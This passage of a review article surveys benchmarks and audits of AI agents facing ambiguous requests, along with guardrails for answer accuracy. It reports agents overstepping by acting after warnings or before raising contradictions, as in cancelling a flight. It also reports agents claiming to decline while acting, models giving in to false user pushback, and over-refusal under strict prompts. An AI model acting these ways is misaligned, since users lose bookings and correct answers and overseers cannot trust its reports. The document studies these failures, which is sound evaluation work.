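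| Step | What the agent does | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes "last month" to mean 1 to 30 November | Yes |
| 2 | Searches the order database and finds 1,200 customers | Nothing to undo |
| 3 | Writes an email thanking them for their November order | Yes |
| 4 | Creates 1,200 voucher codes | Yes, until someone uses one |
| 5 | Sends the emails | No |

If the owner meant the past 30 days, 500 people get a voucher by mistake and 800 miss out. Steps 2 to 5 all follow correctly from step 1, so a check that compares each step with the previous one finds nothing wrong.

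If the owner had asked only for the number of customers, the agent could have given both figures, as Xu and colleagues' method does for database questions. To send the vouchers, it has to choose one list. A mistake in sending vouchers is also more serious than a mistake in reporting a number, so the agent should be surer of its reading before it acts without asking.

### Database requests that take several turns

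Huo, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIRD-INTERACT* that most real database work takes several turns, partly because requests are ambiguous. Their benchmark has a simulated user and includes tasks that change or delete data as well as read it.

CLARITY, a 2026 benchmark by Sarwar and colleagues, also covers ambiguous and unanswerable database questions over several turns. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) reports that its clarification dialogues are fixed in advance. A fixed dialogue can test whether a model uses a clarification correctly, for example by changing the dates in its query once the user says "the past 30 days", but not whether the model would have asked for the clarification or what would have happened after a poorly chosen question.

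*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) identifies two more situations that earlier benchmarks don't specifically test. In one, a clarification raises another question. If the owner says "customers" means people who bought something, the agent may need to ask whether refunded orders count. In the other, the user takes back an earlier choice, and the agent has to drop everything that depended on it.

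### Ambiguity hidden in a long search

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice ambiguities that appear partway through a web search. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points.

1. They wrote a question that requires several linked facts and has one answer.
2. At one to three points, they replaced an identifying detail with a vaguer or false one, so that a search finds several candidates or none.
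3. For each point, they wrote a clue that the simulated user can give if the agent asks.

In one task, an agent must identify a game by Pathea Games that won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards, find the publisher of the game's predecessor, and answer a question about another game from that publisher. The ambiguous version specifies only that the Pathea game "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that wrongly picks *Portia* can still find a publisher and continue, and the later results don't reveal the mistake.

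Gemini 3 Flash plays the user and sees only the current step. If the agent asks about the planned ambiguity, the simulated user gives the clue, which in this case is that the game won the GWB bronze prize. If the agent asks about something else, the simulated user replies that this isn't the point the agent needs to clarify. The simulated user also confirms each correct intermediate answer, and a wrong one ends the run. Real users rarely check every step, so an agent that chose the wrong game would keep working and deliver a wrong final answer.

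The table shows how often five of the eleven models got the final answer right. In the third column, the prompt reminds the agent that the question may be ambiguous.

| Model | Ambiguous tasks | Ambiguous tasks, with reminder | Tasks without the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% |
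| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 42.9% |

Ambiguity lowered accuracy by 27 to 40 percentage points. The reminder recovered only part of this loss, raising average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%. The ordinary prompt, which Tao and colleagues call neutral, already tells the agent to ask if its search results don't identify a single answer. The agents' failure is therefore worse than not thinking to ask, because they often didn't follow an instruction to do so.

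Doubao recognised 47.3% of the ambiguous points at high reasoning effort, up from 37.2% at medium. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4-mini, which asked less often when it reasoned more. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent with search results has two named candidates to compare, while a model without them has to generate the second reading itself.

Newer models may ask for clarification more often. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* notes that Anthropic designed Claude Opus 4.8 to flag uncertainty more often than Opus 4.7, but DiscoBench's results don't include Opus 4.8.

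### Why searching again can be worse than guessing

Tao and colleagues compared what nine models did at the 146 ambiguous points that all nine reached. The figures are averages over the models.

| What the agent did | Share of attempts | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed after at most three searches | 31% | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 35% | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 32% | 93.4% |
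| Asked before searching | 1% | Not reported |

A search can show that two Pathea games won awards, but only the user knows which one they meant. Further searching still leaves the agent with a roughly even chance of choosing the right one. It also takes time and money, and an agent that finds a lot of material about one game may mistake this for evidence that the user meant that game.

The results suggest that extra searching didn't help and that asking helped a great deal, but they don't establish that extra searching makes an answer worse. The shares above imply that the two kinds of guess add up to about 870 attempts, and a 4.6-point gap in a sample that size could easily be chance. Agents probably also search longer at harder points, where any guess is more likely to fail.

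The 93.4% for asking partly reflects the test's design, because annotators had checked that each clue settles the ambiguity. Real users may not remember such a clue, for example which prize a game won. Still, nine of the eleven models each asked about the right ambiguity in at least 87.8% of the cases where they asked anything.

The difference grows with the number of ambiguous points. If a task has three ambiguous points and the outcomes are independent, an agent that guesses each time gets all three right about 18% of the time, compared with about 81% for one that searches and then asks.

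### Tasks an agent should stop

An agent with access to email or a bank account can do more damage than the wrong answers DiscoBench measures. AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests for this risk in 42 simulated environments. It pairs each workable task with a nearly identical one the agent should decline. To pass the second task, the agent must refuse or ask for clarification, and must not carry out the action.

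The 263 pairs cover eight kinds of problem. The table describes five of these kinds and shows how often the 17 models, on average, got both halves of a pair right.

| Problem | Should act | Should stop | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary tool is missing | Check that supplies are available, then request them | The same request, but the agent has no tool for checking | 67% |
| A detail is missing | Save the ticket for a numbered booking | The same request without the number, when several emails fit | 51% |
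| The action is ambiguous | Update an email draft and save it without sending | "Finalize" the draft, which could mean saving or sending it | 39% |
| The conditions conflict | Find a nonstop flight, allowing no stops | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
| The evidence conflicts | Report where the user was when their heart rate peaked | The same request, but the location log contradicts itself | 28% |

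The models noticed a missing tool much more often than an ambiguous instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, got both halves right in 97% of the missing-tool pairs but 33% of the ambiguous-action pairs. Each kind of problem has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models in the same row mean little.

The pairing matters because a test with only one kind of task can give a misleading ranking. Gemini 3 Flash completed the most workable tasks (91.7%) but stopped on only 43.6% of those it should have declined, and came 14th of 17 on pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 76.5% of the workable tasks but stopped correctly on 79.0% of the others, and came second. Since the two tasks in a pair differ in only one respect, a model that passes both has probably detected the problem, rather than tending to stop or proceed in general.

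### Stopping too late

In one task, the user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the conditions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight.

Liu and colleagues sort the runs on tasks that the agent should have declined into four outcomes:

- In 59.9%, the agent stopped and said so.
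- In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting.
- In 17.8%, it didn't take the action but gave no clear refusal or question, so the user might not know that anything was wrong.
- In 2.6%, it took the action or delivered the report, while also telling the user that it had declined.

The fourth outcome is rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to look for damage to repair.

Some problems become visible only while the agent is working, such as a "do not delete" label on a file. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent went ahead after the warning had appeared in a tool's output. In only 3% did the agent act before the warning was visible. Giving agents more information would therefore prevent few of these mistakes.

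The models also weren't more careful when a task involved changing something. They refused or asked in 63.0% of the cases that called for an action and 62.0% of those that called only for a report.

### Adding a warning to the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of this instruction on three models. The mild one lets the agent ask or decline if it can't complete the request correctly or an important detail is unclear. The strict one requires the agent to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools before acting, and forbids guessing missing details.

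| Model | Added text | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| | Mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% |
| | Strict | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| | Mild | 80.5% | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| | Strict | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
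| | Mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% |
| | Strict | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash did better on pairs with the strict text than any of the 17 models did without it. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the same text made it refuse or question 41% of the tasks it should have carried out.

The gains for the other two models are probably larger than most operators would see, because the team wrote the strict text knowing which eight problems the test contains. The mild text, which is closer to what an operator might write without knowing them, still raised the two models' results by 11 to 16 points. An operator should test any such wording on ordinary requests as well as faulty ones before using it.

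### Questions before a long task

An agent can also ask the user all its questions at once before it starts. In the voucher example, it would ask whether "last month" means November or the past 30 days. It could first run both searches, since they change nothing, and skip the question if both returned the same list.

A single round of questions at the start can't catch every problem. In 37% of the AgentAbstain pairs, the problem appears only during the work. An agent can't ask which Pathea game the user means until it has found that two of them won awards. Agents on long tasks therefore need a way to ask questions partway through.

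### Approving a plan

In plan approval, the agent lists its intended steps and waits for the user to accept or change them. This helps with ambiguity only if the plan states the agent's assumptions. "Find last month's customers and send vouchers" repeats the ambiguity, while "Send vouchers to the 1,200 people who ordered from 1 to 30 November" shows how the agent interpreted "last month's customers", so the user can correct it.

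The order of the steps also matters. If the travel agent planned to run every search before cancelling the user's old flight, it might discover in time that it couldn't book the new one.

Neither Tao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measure how many errors a plan-approval step prevents. People may also approve plans without reading them closely. Similarly, participants in Zheng and colleagues' study spent less time checking recommendations if they had answered questions first.

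### Checking the details of an action

Software can check the values in a tool call, such as a date, a recipient or an amount, before the call goes through. In one AgentAbstain task, the user asks for a $5 million transfer from a personal account that holds $4,825.33. Three models tried to make the transfer, and only the lack of funds stopped them. A limit on the amount would have blocked the transfer even if the account had held enough money.

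*Actionable Hallucination Detection* found that a blocked call should come with a message that names the doubtful value. But these checks are weak at catching ambiguity, because both 1 November and 15 November are valid start dates for the voucher search.

Liu and colleagues describe a broader checkpoint proposed by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. It blocks a tool call if the instruction is incomplete or if the agent hasn't verified information it needs or lacks the authority to act. The system then asks the user, runs a limited check or hands the task to a person.

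### Confirming steps that can't be undone

Software can require the user's confirmation before an agent sends, deletes, publishes or pays for anything. Since the models tested in AgentAbstain were no more careful with actions than with reports, building this rule into the tools is safer than leaving the decision to the model.

The rule needn't interrupt people often. About a third of AgentAbstain's 541 tools change anything, and the workable tasks that involve an action require an average of 1.2 calls to those tools. Longer jobs could need many more calls, and an operator might then group similar actions into one request.

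As with a plan, the wording determines whether the user can spot a misreading. The shop owner would learn little from "Send 1,200 emails?" but might notice the mistake if the message also included the order dates and a few of the names. Confirmation also comes after the agent has done most of the work, so it prevents the harm but not the wasted effort. It wouldn't have saved the traveller's flight if the agent had asked only whether to cancel it, because the traveller had already requested that. The agent would also have had to say that it hadn't yet found a replacement.

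## Results from deployed systems

Most of the results so far come from benchmarks, which rarely test the whole product users see. Evidence about deployed products comes from auditors who put their own questions to commercial models, a few operators who publish records of what went wrong, and databases of press reports about failures. Auditors can measure how often a product's answers are poor, but not how many errors its guardrails prevent, because outsiders can't switch the guardrails off.

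### Financial questions

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports that leading models got 57% of answers to financial questions wrong, one of the highest error rates in a recent audit. According to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026), Saturn put 121 questions on subjects such as debt, pensions and inheritance tax to 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked each question five times and excluded one retired model from the 57% figure.

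An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required, so an answer with nothing false in it could still count as wrong. Omissions made up 55.5% of the failures, with 18.4% missing a required figure, limit or deadline and 37.1% incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated guidance for 2.3%. If these shares apply to the 57% of answers that failed, only three or four answers in 100 failed because of an invented rule.

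Even a few wrong answers can be costly. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*, says that Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension rule incorrectly, which could have left the user with a £17,500 tax bill. In another test, a model falsely stated that borrowers can stop repaying a student loan when they move abroad.

The failure rate rose from 46% of answers on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, to 88% on scenarios with several parts and interacting tax rules. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 67% of the time on these scenarios. Part of this gap must come from the scoring, because an answer that has to cover more points has more chances to miss one.

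Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it benefits if general chatbots look unreliable. The consumer organisation Which? does not sell such software, and chatbots also got modest accuracy scores in its test of money questions, from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Which? used different questions and scoring, so its results support Saturn's general finding but not the exact figure.

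### Election questions

An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, separates incomplete answers from false ones. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026, with web search turned on. For each of ten American states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims, and asked each question in English and Spanish.

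The researchers prepared a full reference answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model compared the responses with these reference answers, and seven analysts then graded the responses by hand. A response counted as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, lose a ballot or be turned away. It counted as outdated if it presented old dates or rules as current, and as inaccurate if it contradicted the reference answer in some other way.

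In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete (16%), outdated (6%) or inaccurate (6%); the separate figures add up to 28% because of rounding. Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day in two answers.

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | About 50% |
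| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Some of the Spanish figures are calculated from the drops given in the report. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions per language, once each, so the five-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini in English could be due to chance. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, which probably raised the error rate.

The leading questions caused less trouble. No model endorsed a false claim more than 4% of the time in English, although Muse Spark and Gemini gave hedged answers to about a fifth of these questions.

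A grounding check would miss many of the failures on the ordinary questions, such as an omitted deadline or a date taken from an outdated page. The kinds of sources a model cited also had no clear relation to its accuracy. An operator who covers a narrow subject could instead list the points that each type of answer needs, as the researchers did for their references, and check each answer for them.

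### Questions with a missing or false detail

In the election study, the location attached to the query showed which state's rules applied. Users often leave such details out, and Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* has some evidence of what happens when they do. For ten weeks in 2026, staff at this British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. They marked answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), reporting on what appears to be the same test, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

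Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But when the rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. "How much does a prescription cost?" is one such question, because only England charges for prescriptions. This is direct evidence that live models give a single answer to underspecified questions. This kind of error should be one of the easier ones to fix, since a model can list the rule for each nation.

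Repeating the questions daily exposed a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. A user who asks only once cannot know that the answer will be different the next day. Resampling could catch a change caused by randomness in the model, but not one caused by new search results or a product update.

Users also get details wrong in their questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. On four of the days, the researchers altered one fact in each question about the United States and Canada, for example by attributing something to the wrong person. The four leading models they tested this way scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions, but only 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.

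| Model | Flagged the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

Gemini and Claude's reasoning often identified the false detail, but the models still chose a wrong answer. Similarly, other models classify questions as ambiguous but don't request clarification. Grok did best because its search often returned the right facts even when Grok had missed the false detail. All of these models date from February 2026 or earlier.

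### Errors that begin in the search

The Stanford researchers also used three language models to sort all 1,497 wrong answers to the ordinary questions by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot hadn't found relevant content. In another 32.7%, it used a related source that gave different facts. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%, but the chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

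A grounding check would pass that answer because the site supports it. When the chatbots found the right article, they almost always answered correctly. Better search would therefore prevent more errors on short factual questions like these than a better check on the finished answer.

Legal research tools are an older example of systems that make errors despite using retrieval. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI tools from two major legal publishers each hallucinated in more than 17% of queries. It also cites a separate study in which general-purpose models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their answers about American federal court cases. The two studies used different questions, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure how much retrieval helped. The publishers may also have changed their tools since then, so the 17%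 figure may be out of date.

### Pressure from the user

Most of these audits end each conversation after one question. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London that continued the conversation. All 15 models eventually abandoned accurate answers about the climate when users pushed back. Accuracy was only 33.8% on questions that required policy analysis. A guardrail has to check every reply, because checking only the first would miss later changes.

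### Testing the model instead of the product

De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models in their election study through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. They acknowledge that voters may therefore see different answers in the apps. Such audits also provide little evidence about output guardrails, because the tests may have bypassed them.

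Consumer products are harder to study because they can change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that from about 2 February 2026, Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links. The change was uneven and seemed stronger for questions about elections. A list of links avoids the risk of a wrong summary but leaves the user to find the answer, so the error rate and coverage probably both fell. When the researchers asked Google AI why its output had changed, its answer mentioned accuracy, hallucinations and making money. A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence, so it isn't clear that the change was meant as a guardrail.

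### One operator's record of failures

An operator can see faults that an auditor can't. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a nightly digest, and sends the results to its owner by chat. By June 2026, the system had 4,286 automatic tests of its code and 827 further checks on how it was set up and running. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and people discovered about 70% of them by reading the output and noticing something wrong.

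Most of the incidents were ordinary software faults, but in four of them the system turned an error or misplaced text into a plausible false message.

1. A malformed character in some collected text broke a request to a language model.
2. The server returned an error message.
3. A logging mistake stored that message where the system kept material for its digest.
4. A second model call, which was supposed to find themes in the material, wrote about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that didn't exist.
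5. The owner received this as a routine digest.

A grounding check might have flagged the claim of a crisis, since an error message doesn't support it. The most important fix was simpler and came earlier in the chain. Wu sent log messages to a separate channel so they couldn't reach the model as source material.

Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, but could have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the failure involved something nobody had thought to check. Wu judged that, for 13 of the 15, checks added afterwards would block at least half of the same problem in future.

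A prevention rate near 0% is almost guaranteed because the record contains only failures that had already got past the checks. The checks may have stopped many other failures that never became incidents. The 87% is a judgment about what the new checks cover, not a count of repeat failures that they stopped. It also comes from one system, and Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped to build the system and draft the paper.

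A guardrail can stop working without anyone noticing. For months, 67 of the checks ran empty code and reported success. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault and seeing the check still pass. Operators can test an output guardrail the same way, by regularly giving it answers they know are wrong.

Wu also used a model judge to review the previous day's messages. The judge found real problems, including a fabrication, but it once reported that a message had been cut off when it hadn't. The judge had received only a sample of the text.

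### Measurements of guardrails in live use

Few published studies compare a live service before and after an accuracy guardrail was added, and there seem to be no published randomised trials. Vendors' accuracy figures are no substitute because they may come from test sets rather than customers' traffic. The "up to 99%" that AWS advertises apparently comes from a test set.

In Wu's one before-and-after result, certain suspicious patterns in one job's output, such as long causal chains and claims that one thing must follow from another, fell by 53% to 92% after Wu added source labels and instructions against fabrication. However, the instructions targeted those same patterns, so the drop shows that the model followed them but not that it made fewer false statements. Wu also had no comparison group.

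In a 2024 study of German state elections, AlgorithmWatch reported that its work had substantially improved the reliability of Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation. This suggests that outside testing can improve safeguards. But a safeguard that catches more election questions may also block more harmless ones, so judging the improvement requires measuring how often it does each.

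A randomised test would not need to be large. The operator would send a random half of the questions through the guardrail and have people label a sample of the delivered answers from each half, without knowing which half they came from. If the guardrail lowered the error rate among delivered answers from 5% to 1.2%, as in the earlier example of 10,000 answers, a little over 300 labelled answers from each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. For the hard questions in that example, where the error rate fell only from 30% to 23%, the operator would need about 600 from each half. Companies may already run such tests privately, since they routinely compare versions of their products.

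### Reports of incidents

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what happens after AI systems fail in public. They took 9,705 entries from three collections of incidents: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Each entry was represented by one media article. A language model extracted the responses that the article mentioned, and the researchers classified 6,893 of the entries. They started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk and added four categories:

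- correcting or restricting the system
- legal and regulatory action
- financial and market measures
- avoidance and denial

The added categories account for about 40% of the 23,994 labels. Depending on the collection, 77% to 81% of the classified entries contain at least one of these categories. Public responses to failures therefore often include steps, such as lawsuits, restrictions or denials, that a list of technical and organisational safeguards would leave out.

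In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the court fined them and their firm. The fine may make other lawyers more careful, but it does not change the model.

Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that these records can't show which remedies work. An article may report a promise that the company never keeps, and a single article can't show whether the failure happened again. The collections also cover many kinds of AI failure, not only wrong answers, and they depend on what journalists notice. Successes are missing because there is usually no news story when a guardrail blocks a wrong answer. The entries also don't give the number of questions a system answered without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

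Wu recommends that every incident report state how long the failure stayed hidden and who noticed it. For wrong answers, it would also help to record the user's exact question, whether a guardrail checked the answer, and the result of that check. Investigators could then tell whether the guardrail missed the error or never ran.
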